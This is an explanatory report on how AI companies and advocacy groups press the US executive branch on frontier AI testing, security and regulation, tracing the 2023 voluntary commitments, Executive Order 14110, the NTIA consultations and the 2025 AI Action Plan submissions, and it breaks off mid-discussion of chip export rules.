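# What AI developers ask of the White House on frontier AI safety and security, and what becomes of it

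## How companies and campaigners put their case to the White House

The companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, regularly tell the United States government how they think it should test, secure and regulate those models. Campaign groups, universities, trade associations and private citizens do the same. Some of these requests are made in letters that anyone can read online, and others in meetings that leave almost no record. The route affects whether officials have a legal duty to deal with a request and how much outsiders can find out about it afterwards.

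An outsider can see that a finished policy matches what a company asked for, but it is usually harder to tell whether the request led to the policy. Officials may have already wanted the same thing or heard it from many other people.

### What the requests are about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes as better models appear. Official definitions are narrower. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose skill at cyber operations passes a threshold on a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, decides which models pass. The order did not set the threshold but gave agencies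 60 days to do so, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress. Because the test covers only cyber operations, a model could lead the world in biology and still fall outside the category.

Safety means preventing serious harm from a model's misuse or from its own behaviour. Training a model to refuse to help users design a pathogen is safety work. Security means protecting models from theft and the country from AI-enabled attack, for instance by keeping a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's learned parameters. The two overlap, because a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network has both misused the model and carried out an AI-enabled attack.

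Usage in Washington is even looser. The Congressional Research Service gives "encoding alignment with human values" as its example of safety and protection from cyberattack as its example of security. It sees federal policy moving from safety towards security between President Biden's AI order of October 2023 and the Trump order of June 2026. A campaigner who wants "safety testing" and a company that offers "security testing" may therefore mean the same test or two quite different ones, depending on which dangers the testers would look for.

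### Who receives them

Two of the relevant offices are in the Executive Office of the President, the President's own staff. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the President on science and ran the public consultation for the 2025 AI Action Plan. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy.

The Commerce Department is the other main place where companies and campaigners put their case. It contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards laboratory, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on telecommunications and internet policy. NIST houses the centre that tests frontier models. The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it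 into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

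The centre's work has changed less than its name. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly the same as the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, and serves as "industry's primary point of contact" within the government. The list includes no equivalent contact for campaign groups or the public. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a centre in NIST by statute, under the name "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

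A company or campaign that writes to the office that seems most relevant may not reach the people in charge. Under the June 2026 order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on testing frontier models, while the National Cyber Director, OSTP's head and NIST have consulting roles.

### The instruments

A request can end up in several kinds of government action, and outsiders have very different claims on each.

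| Instrument | What it is | What outsiders can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (RFI) | A notice inviting written views before officials make policy | A chance to write in, with no right to an answer |
| Notice-and-comment rule | A binding regulation that an agency writes under powers from Congress | Normally advance notice, a comment period, a reply to significant comments and access to the courts |
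| Executive order | A written directive from the President, mostly to federal agencies | In most cases, publication after signature |
| Voluntary commitment | A public pledge by companies to the government, with no legal penalty of its own | Whatever text the parties release |
| Recommendations to Congress | An administration's proposals for new law | The ordinary legislative process, if Congress takes the proposals up |

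Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly. Biden's order of October 2023 lasted until 20 January 2025, when Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. Voluntary arrangements can be private. NIST's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release but, according to the Congressional Research Service, did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The recommendations in the Trump administration's National Policy Framework for AI of March 2026 have no force unless Congress legislates.

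### The duty to answer, and where it stops

An outsider's strongest right comes from section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*. Before making a binding rule, an agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, giving the proposed terms or at least the issues. It must then let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments". After considering the relevant material, the agency issues the rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose.

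The requirement that the agency respond to comments comes from judges, not from that text. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, describes how courts long treated silence on an important objection as a sign of arbitrary decision-making. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, stating as a matter of procedure that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The Court did not explain this statement, and Levin notes that the case did not really depend on it, but appeals courts have followed it without hesitation.

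Much then depends on what counts as "significant". A common test is whether the comment is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. An agency may ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. Judges disagree about borderline cases. Levin gives the example of two appeals courts that considered the same conservation group's comment on a tax regulation. The first held that the Treasury had answered the comment too cursorily, and the second held that it was too vague to need an answer.

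Courts can enforce the duty when a disappointed party sues. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) the Supreme Court put a federal air-pollution plan on hold. Industry commenters had objected that the plan might stop being cost-effective if it covered fewer states than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intended, and the Court found that the EPA had given no reasoned reply. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, found only one comment in a large file that raised the objection, and thought it ambiguous.

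An agency can respond properly to comments and still reject every request in them, but it has to give a public reason, and a judge can review whether that reason holds up. This process can take years. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites the recent revision of the national air-quality standard for fine particles, in which changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. An administration that believes AI is changing month by month has an obvious motive to choose another way to act.

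Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts. Its notice-and-comment steps also don't apply to general statements of policy, or where an agency finds good cause to skip them. A request for information (RFI) doesn't trigger those steps because it proposes no rule, so officials can collect thousands of answers and publish a national plan without ever explaining how they assessed them.

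Executive orders are also exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not subject to the Act's requirements. Opponents can still challenge an order for exceeding the President's powers, but Richards (2021) reports in *Executive Orders* that procedural challenges have not succeeded, so a lack of consultation is not a ground for overturning an order.

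The Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018) explains that an agency will probably have to go through notice and comment if it carries out an order by making or amending a binding rule. The June 2026 order left little room for that on model testing. It told agencies to design a "voluntary framework with AI developers", gave no authority for mandatory licensing, and denied everyone any enforceable right in a closing clause. Because a voluntary framework is not a binding rule, section 553 gave no one else a right to comment on it.

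### Out of public view

President Kennedy set out the usual procedure for writing an executive order in a 1962 executive order. A draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget, which circulates it to interested agencies. Richards describes arguments over wording that commonly run to three drafts and three rounds of comments. Justice Department lawyers then check the draft's legality, and the White House Staff Secretary makes sure that the relevant White House offices agree. The White House can skip any of these steps without legal consequence, and has done so for important orders.

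The public has no role in that sequence. Companies have no official role either, but an official who wants to know whether a clause is workable can call a developer or send it the text. Outsiders mostly learn of such exchanges from the press. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days with advanced models before their release, while the signed version gave it about a month. Comparing the two versions shows that the period was shortened, but not who asked for the change or whether officials would have made it anyway.

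Paid lobbying is disclosed more regularly. Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act after finding that the public needs to know about paid efforts to influence "both the legislative and executive branches", according to the U.S. Code. The Code counts contacting officials about an executive order or any other federal policy as lobbying. A lobbying firm must register a client once its income from that client passes $3,500 in a quarter, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits compliance for Congress. Quarterly reports must list the client, the lobbyists, the specific issues, the agencies they contacted and the income or expenses.

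A lobbying report names the agency contacted, but the law does not require it to name the official or give the words of the request. Everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President counts as an official under the law, including staff at OSTP and the Office of the National Cyber Director, but a career scientist at NIST generally does not. Comments in a public docket are also exempt, as the Children's Hospital Association noted in a 2018 legal guide, but that exemption does little harm because the comments are already public.

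Campaign groups also hire lobbyists and take meetings, and no law reserves this private route for companies. Unlike campaigners, though, companies can offer the government models that it wants to examine.

### One request by two routes

Take an imagined request: the government should test frontier models before their release.

When a campaign group sends a letter in reply to an OSTP request for information, the letter can appear online under the group's name some weeks later. That is roughly what happened to the 10,068 responses in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the public file of the 2025 consultation. NITRD, the federal computing-research office, first removed duplicates and proprietary or sensitive personal information. Some dockets are less open. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 40 federal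 AI dockets and had to use freedom-of-information requests to get 146 comments that agencies had not made public.

Anyone can compare the group's letter with the policy once it comes out. If the policy includes the testing the group asked for, the letter may have persuaded someone, two hundred other letters may have made the same point, or officials may have decided before they opened the docket. The group gets no reply that would show which of these happened. It could write again when CAISSI drafts its testing guidance; NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a document about how to measure the extra capability that people gain from using these systems. But that document doesn't bind developers. The group would be entitled to a reasoned answer only if an agency proposed a binding rule on testing, and it could then go to court if the agency didn't give one.

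Suppose a developer makes its request privately. It supports testing before release if the testing is voluntary and lasts no more than two weeks. Its head of policy tells someone in the National Cyber Director's office this, and later sends back a paragraph of a draft order with both conditions added. The President signs an order that contains them.

An outsider can read the signed order in the Federal Register. After the quarter ends, a lobbying report may list the developer's name, an entry such as "executive order on AI testing", the office its lobbyists contacted, and a sum of money that also covers their other work. The marked-up paragraph becomes public only if somebody leaks it or a freedom-of-information request happens to cover it, and the requester would have to guess that it existed. The developer may well have also filed a public comment that supports "appropriate testing" but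 doesn't mention the two weeks. A reader who compared that comment with the order would find only a loose match, and couldn't tell that the order matches the marked-up paragraph exactly.

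## 2023 and 2024: voluntary commitments, open consultations and the Biden order

In the spring of 2023 the Biden administration took requests both publicly and privately. NTIA opened a docket in April on how to hold AI developers accountable. In May the President and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and by July the White House had a text that those four companies and three others would sign. Officials consulted 20 foreign governments about it, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but they never released a draft for public comment.

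### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight pledges. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. In the summary below, red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it could do, and weights are a model's learned parameters.

| Pledge | What the companies said they would do | Only for models beyond the July 2023 frontier? |
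|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts probe major new models for weapons, cyber, self-replication and societal risks | Yes |
| Information sharing | Set up or join a forum on safety standards, and work towards sharing news of dangerous capabilities | No |
| Security of weights | Restrict access to unreleased weights, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely | Yes |
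| Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who find weaknesses | Yes |
| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or similar labels for audio and images, but not for text | Yes |
| Public reports | Publish each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests | Yes |
| Research on societal risks | Support trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and child protection | No |
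| Social benefits | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help to train workers | No |

The last column matters because pledges that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text said included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The testing pledge therefore covered none of the chatbots then on the market. It didn't even require a company to test a new model that was only as capable as GPT-4, as Tim Fist pointed out in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

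Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most were unlikely to surpass GPT-4, so the July wording would have committed them to little. For this group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. It also loosened the red-teaming pledge, under which companies would now attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple joined in July 2024.

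Critics noticed that nothing in the pledges required a company to change its plans after a bad test result. A company could find that its model helped people build weapons, report this and release the model anyway. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research group GovAI, listed this among the notable omissions, along with the lack of criteria for letting the public download a model's weights. The White House's summary said only that companies should release weights when they meant to and had considered the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called that line "a gaping hole". Meta had released its Llama 2 model the week before, and within a day someone had put an uncensored variant online.

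The other complaint was about enforcement. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported for the Associated Press that the pledges did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. James Steyer, head of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, told them that technology companies had often broken voluntary promises. The White House didn't really dispute the point, and its text called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

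In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the 16 signatories had kept their eight pledges. They broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. The average was 53%. Inflection, one of the original seven signatories, scored 37%, and Apple scored 13%.

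The worst results were for model weight security, where eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; the individual scores fit the lower figure.) But a zero means that the researchers found no published proof, and only the pledge on public reports committed companies to publishing anything. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights. Some high scores are just as unreliable. The average for marking AI content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images got full credit.

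Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on only 76% of them. They blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to have "protected children". The scores also cannot show that the pledges changed any company's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies scored higher than later signatories because the pledges were a closer fit with their business practices.

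### What developers asked for in 2023

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) drew roughly 1,447 comments by the June deadline, according to the agency's count (NTIA, 2023). In May, OSTP opened a second, broader consultation on how to reduce AI's risks, CyberScoop reported. OSTP wanted the public's answers for a national AI strategy, but the administration's main AI policy that year was the October executive order. The developers' positions are clearest in their comments to NTIA and in the papers Microsoft published around the same time.

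OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. A developer might need a licence before creating a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. To hold the licence, it might have to assess risks before release and maintain strong security. OpenAI suggested that also licensing computing providers could help with enforcement. It was more guarded about audits, saying that outside assessments "may be increasingly valuable" and that the choice of auditors needed more thought.

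OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress in May that a new agency should issue such licences. OpenAI's comment on the docket names no agency, although the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* reported on the docket as if the company had repeated Altman's request there.

Microsoft made the most detailed case for licences. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) appeared on 25 May, partly in reply to the White House's call for commitments. It proposed that a new agency license highly capable models, and that AI controlling critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, run only in licensed data centres that could shut it down. On 19 July, two days before the joint pledges, Microsoft (2023) explained how a licence might work:

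- The regulator would set a threshold based on computing power or, preferably, on capability, so that the rules caught only a small number of very advanced models.
- A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator before a large training run and look for dangerous capabilities.
- Internal and external experts would test the model at several points before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards.
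- Data-centre operators would need licences of their own, covering cybersecurity and physical security, and would in some cases have to know who their customers were.

Microsoft was one of the largest operators of such data centres, so it was offering to put its own business under licence. This would have cost it money, but would probably have cost a new competitor proportionately more. In the same paper, Microsoft asked that companies selling AI for important government decisions be required to attest that they followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from January 2023. A President could impose this requirement without Congress.

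Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) recommended mandatory red-teaming by outsiders as a condition of release, either through a central body such as NIST or by giving researchers access. It also called for technically skilled outside auditors and for developers to register large training runs confidentially with their government before starting them. If a model crossed a risk threshold and its safeguards fell short, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. The comment didn't recommend licences, but this rule would serve much of the same purpose. Anthropic also argued that developers shouldn't be solely liable for harm, since they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model.

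Google opposed creating a new regulator. Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* quotes the company's preference for a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which NIST would advise the agencies that already oversee medicine, transport and other fields. This is an argument against a new agency, though not necessarily against licences. The Washington Examiner noted that the approach would be difficult because NIST has no enforcement power. Scale AI, which supplies training data, thought existing rules already addressed many of the issues.

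Opposition to licensing itself came mainly from people who expected it to harm them. Free-market advocates and some in the industry feared that a licensing agency would protect incumbents, and licensing could also hinder open-source developers. O'Brien and Miller found the same worry among smaller competitors, who doubted they could afford to comply.

Garcia (2023), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, called on behalf of a consumer group for enforceable rules and expert regulation. This position was closer to Microsoft's than to Google's, so the debate did not simply divide companies from the public. Imbue, an AI company, analyzed about 1,200 comments from individuals in the docket in *The need for trust* and found them overwhelmingly negative about AI. Lost jobs and copyright came up far more often than uncontrollable systems.

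NTIA, which could only advise, reported in March 2024. Its head, Alan Davidson, said that the government should require independent audits of the highest-risk systems, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). Axios (2024) listed other recommendations, including registries of high-risk deployments, a review of liability rules and money for the AI Safety Institute, but no licensing scheme. The audits resemble Anthropic's earlier request only loosely, because Davidson's examples were systems that directly affect people's physical safety or health, whereas Anthropic was writing about general-purpose frontier models.

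### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main provision for frontier developers was a reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. A company training a sufficiently large model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training activities, who owned the weights, how it protected them and what its red-team tests had found.

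"Sufficiently large" meant more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Commerce could change these interim figures. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second had to report them too. A cluster running at that peak would reach the main training threshold in about twelve days. No model was publicly known to have crossed that threshold when Biden signed the order, so this duty, like the July testing pledge, was aimed at the next generation of models.

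The order didn't require anyone to pass a test or get permission before a release. It included the request on which OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic broadly agreed, that the government should know about large training runs, but left out the licences that divided the industry. The White House may have listened to the companies and dropped whatever they couldn't agree on, but the outcome fits equally well with its lawyers having found a statute for demanding information and none for licensing models. The administration had also said in July that it was already working on an order.

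Anthropic had wanted outside testing to be a precondition of release. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce announced a few days after the order, did not provide that either, because it tested only by voluntary agreement.

Commerce began by demanding reports from companies directly. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, and took comments for a month. The bureau hadn't issued a final rule, or the responses to comments that would have come with it, when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments stayed in place because nobody had formally undone them.

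### The open-weight consultation

Biden's order also required Commerce to consult the public about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and to report back to the President. NTIA, which was given the job, had to weigh the risks and benefits of such models and recommend what the government should do about them. It accepted comments from late February 2024 through 27 March. Its notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions.

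*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) counts 326 comments to NTIA. Individuals sent 241 of them, including 81 sent anonymously. The anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. Firms sent 30 comments, universities and research institutes 25, non-profits 17, trade associations 9 and others 4.

Openness lets anyone study, adapt and run the model, including on their own machine, without asking its developer. The drawback is that nobody can withdraw the model after release. In its comment, OpenAI (2024) gave the example of state-backed hackers who had been using its models to help with cyberattacks until it worked with Microsoft to cut them off. If OpenAI had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware and it would never have seen them. OpenAI also acknowledged that open releases had helped researchers and product developers, and said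 that the country needed both open and closed releases.

OpenAI proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should check them for catastrophic risk before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights, and should reduce any high risk they found. For an open model, the check should include modifying it as a malicious user might. OpenAI proposed exempting developers of much cheaper models, because the risk looked low and the assessment could take up a large part of a small budget.

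The same company had supported licences nine months earlier. In its 2024 comment, it doesn't mention them and strongly supports the AI Safety Institute's "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach". NTIA was asking a different question this time, so the omission doesn't prove that the company had dropped its support for licences, but its tone had certainly changed.

Other commenters also had a stake in the answer. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) described the company as one of the few to have released both closed and open advanced models, Gemini and the smaller Gemma. Public Knowledge wanted AI developers held to a higher standard of accountability than the rest of the software industry, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA Fields Recommendations for New AI Liability Framework* (2024).

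NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It concluded that the evidence at the time neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and be ready to act if they grew.

Supporters of open models got what they most wanted, no restrictions. The outcome was also consistent with OpenAI's request for a "flexible and adaptable" policy and a better science of risk. Because the conclusion matched what so many commenters had requested, the match can't show whose comments influenced it.

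### Whether governments used what they heard

Aaronson and Moreno compared the open-weight consultation with one that Australia held in 2023 on responsible AI and one that Colombia held in early 2024 on a draft AI roadmap. For each, they examined how and when the government approached the public, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. They then placed each country on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide.

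Australia received only 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. NTIA publicised its request through speeches at Washington think tanks and a Federal Register notice, and the authors found little sign of other outreach. Australia gave people two months to comment and held roundtables and an online town hall. Colombia gave them just over a week and published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. The Colombian ministry told the authors by email that it had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones.

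In the American case, they conclude that NTIA's report mentioned the consultation but didn't show how the comments had influenced it. They credit all three governments with informing, consulting and acknowledging the public, but none with being responsive.

The evidence is too weak to support the study's subtitle, which says that policymakers "are not really listening". A government can use a comment without saying so. To detect that, the study would have had to compare the requests in each comment with the final policy, and it doesn't report doing so. It faults Davidson for saying in a speech on 21 March 2024 that NTIA had "listened to concerns" without describing them, but comments didn't close until 27 March, so his speech isn't evidence that NTIA ignored them. The verdict on Australia is also harsh, since by the study's own account the government published a response that linked concerns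 to planned measures and replied to suggestions in particular submissions, and it also set up a temporary expert group.

The study still supports the narrower finding that someone who wrote to NTIA could not learn from the agency what difference the letter had made. It doesn't show whether companies fared any better. It sorts the 30 firms and 241 individuals by type but doesn't trace either group's requests into the July report, and it doesn't cover meetings or calls outside the docket.

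## Spring 2025: what developers asked for in the AI Action Plan consultation

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order put his science adviser, his AI and crypto "czar" and the National Security Advisor in charge of an AI Action Plan. Two weeks later OSTP asked the public what the plan should contain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft replied, and so did the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members were those five companies and Amazon.

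### What the notice invited

OSTP's wording strongly suggested that it wanted proposals for less regulation. In the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), published in the Federal Register on 6 February, officials sought ideas to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. They considered Biden's order burdensome, although it had asked frontier developers for reports without requiring them to get permission. A company that proposed compulsory tests before release would have been asking for stricter rules than the ones officials had just scrapped.

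Officials would still take comments on "any relevant AI policy topic". Their twenty examples ranged from energy and chips to cybersecurity, safety standards and plain "risks". Each respondent could send up to 15 pages by 15 March, a little over five weeks later. (The White House afterwards called it seven weeks, which is about right only if the count starts at the executive order.)

Respondents also had to state that the government could reuse their text in the plan "without attribution". Readers could still spot a copied paragraph by comparing the two documents, but officials who reworded a company's idea would have no reason to name the company. Anthropic later wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its consultation response.

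For almost six weeks after the deadline, the public could read only what respondents chose to release. Anthropic was among the first to publish, on 6 March (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). OpenAI and Google followed a week later. Meta gave its text to Platformer's journalist (*America crafts an AI action plan*). Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported Microsoft's priorities from a summary its reporters had seen. OSTP released all the responses on 24 April. NITRD counts 10,068, compared with an early tally of 8,755 that the law firm Mintz (2025) had reported.

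### Who should test the models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Frontier Model Forum all wanted the government to be able to test frontier models for national security dangers, mainly that the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) gives a good reason to involve officials: the government has intelligence about such weapons that nobody else has. A company can ask its model how to make a virus more dangerous, but may not know whether the answer would work.

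The companies' July 2023 pledge on red-teaming also covered self-replication and risks to society, but in 2025 the four named neither as a danger for the government to test for.

Anthropic (2025) gave the most detailed plan. It wanted the Commerce Department to keep the AI Safety Institute. Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that mass firings had hit both the institute and NIST at the time. Under the plan, NIST would work with the intelligence agencies and the defence department to develop tests and a protocol for applying them systematically. The testers would need classified computers and a team that understood both national security and AI.

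Anthropic backed this up with two findings. The first was that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, which the company said voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed. The second was that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January for anyone to download, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was plain. Anthropic conceded that R1 had no direct national security capabilities. The second finding is therefore evidence of weak safeguards, and the case for testing depends on what a stronger model with equally weak safeguards could do.

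Anthropic believed that developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the means to gather such evidence. In 2023 the company had asked for outside red-teaming to be a condition of release. Its 2025 submission leaves open how much evidence would be enough and what would follow if a model did badly. None of the bulleted recommendations asks for a legal duty to test.

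OpenAI wanted testing to stay "purely voluntary and optional". Its submission, by Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed an exchange. Developers would keep the government informed about risks and useful capabilities, and agencies would set up places to test models on their own secure premises. The Commerce Department, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", would run a single "front door" for the companies. In return, developers that took part would get:

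- classified intelligence about foreign spies and about dangers that frontier models could worsen
- an easier path to government contracts
- strong protection for the information they shared
- protection from liability, including exemption from state laws on frontier-model security

Lehane's example of such a law was California's SB 1047, a bill that the state's governor had vetoed the previous September.

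As Meyer pointed out, most leading developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for government testing under Biden. OpenAI was now asking for legal protection in return. This might have given officials some leverage, since a developer that left the programme would presumably lose the protection. But Lehane set no minimum requirements for participants, so a company could have escaped state safety rules just by joining. The White House also couldn't have granted the exemption by itself. Meyer took the proposal to be an alternative to federal legislation, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that displacing state law "will require an act of Congress".

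Google also favoured voluntary tests, with the Commerce Department and NIST in the lead. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) suggested that they write guidelines for "responsible scaling", the practice of adding safeguards as models become more capable, and help private testing firms grow. The company also wanted a "test once, run everywhere" international norm, under which a developer works with its "home government" on narrow tests and other governments accept the result.

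Google's stated aim was to stop foreign governments from using duplicate tests as a trade barrier. The norm would also spare the company the cost and delay of repeated testing in the many countries where it operates. Its weakness is that it depends on the quality of the home test. If American testing were voluntary and narrow, other governments would give up their own checks and rely on a result that might not cover the dangers they care about.

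The Frontier Model Forum asked Washington to work more closely with foreign testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Its other requests were ones that all six members could presumably accept: research on how to measure what models can do, voluntary tests by government experts before and after release, and testbeds at places such as Sandia National Laboratories. It made no request about state laws, copyright or chip exports.

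Meta and Microsoft therefore supported voluntary government testing through the forum, whatever they emphasised in their own filings. Microsoft had called for licences in 2023. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists laws against deepfake fraud, the use of AI in defence and better cybersecurity under Microsoft's 2025 requests on trust, safety and national security. It does not mention licences. Microsoft later announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it had agreed to let CAISI help test its frontier models.

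### Stolen weights, shared intelligence and incidents

Anthropic tied the protection of model weights to the control of chips. Export controls are supposed to deny China the computing power it would need to train the best models. A thief who copies a finished model gets the product of all that computing without owning the chips, so Anthropic thought that even one successful theft could badly damage the whole system of controls. It asked the government to:

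- open classified and unclassified channels between developers and intelligence agencies, like the information-sharing centres for critical infrastructure
- speed up security clearances for company staff
- have NIST write cyber and physical security standards for the computers that train and run AI
- have NIST write standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights and user data encrypted even during processing
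- use federal purchasing requirements to reward better security

Purchasing requirements would suit a developer that already spent heavily on security, and a company that didn't sell to the government could ignore them.

Anthropic also proposed that the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence study what security rules might eventually be needed to keep control of "highly agentic models", which act with little human direction. It is the only recommendation in the submission that relates to harm from a model's own behaviour. A single proposed study does little to answer one reader of Anthropic's summary, who complained on a web forum that the company had written only about misuse and beating China, when an AI system could also go wrong by accident.

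OpenAI discussed model weights mostly in connection with data centres abroad. Lehane suggested that operators in friendly countries should protect weights, vet staff, avoid Chinese equipment and have no dealings with hostile militaries. OpenAI was wary of controls on the weights themselves, adding "if any" when it mentioned them, because it also wanted American models to win customers from Chinese ones. Google proposed joint research with the government on securing data centres and chips.

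All three companies wanted more intelligence sharing. OpenAI emphasized what the government could tell developers, Google asked for "expanded threat sharing with industry", and Anthropic wanted both developers and the government to report malicious uses of models they had seen. None asked for a legal duty to report incidents, although, according to Just Security, several think tanks called for a national database of AI failures. A voluntary channel would work well enough for foreign hacking, where the company is the victim and wants help, but companies are less likely to use it to report their own mistakes.

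On safety, the developers came closest to open disagreement over disclosure. Anthropic ended its submission by urging the administration to "encourage" companies to share more about how they test and protect their models, and to move towards a common standard. Google wanted the government to oppose any disclosure rule that would expose trade secrets or give attackers a guide to a model's defences. It preferred the existing practice of publishing model cards and technical reports, which describe a model and its tests. Both of Google's reasons have some force as grounds for keeping certain details confidential, but they don't explain why a developer couldn't be required to publish, say, which dangers it had tested for.

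### Chips and open models

The argument over chips was mainly about the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to stop China from getting American chips through third countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers: fewer than 20 could import advanced chips without a cap, most could import them up to a cap, and China and a few others faced strict controls.

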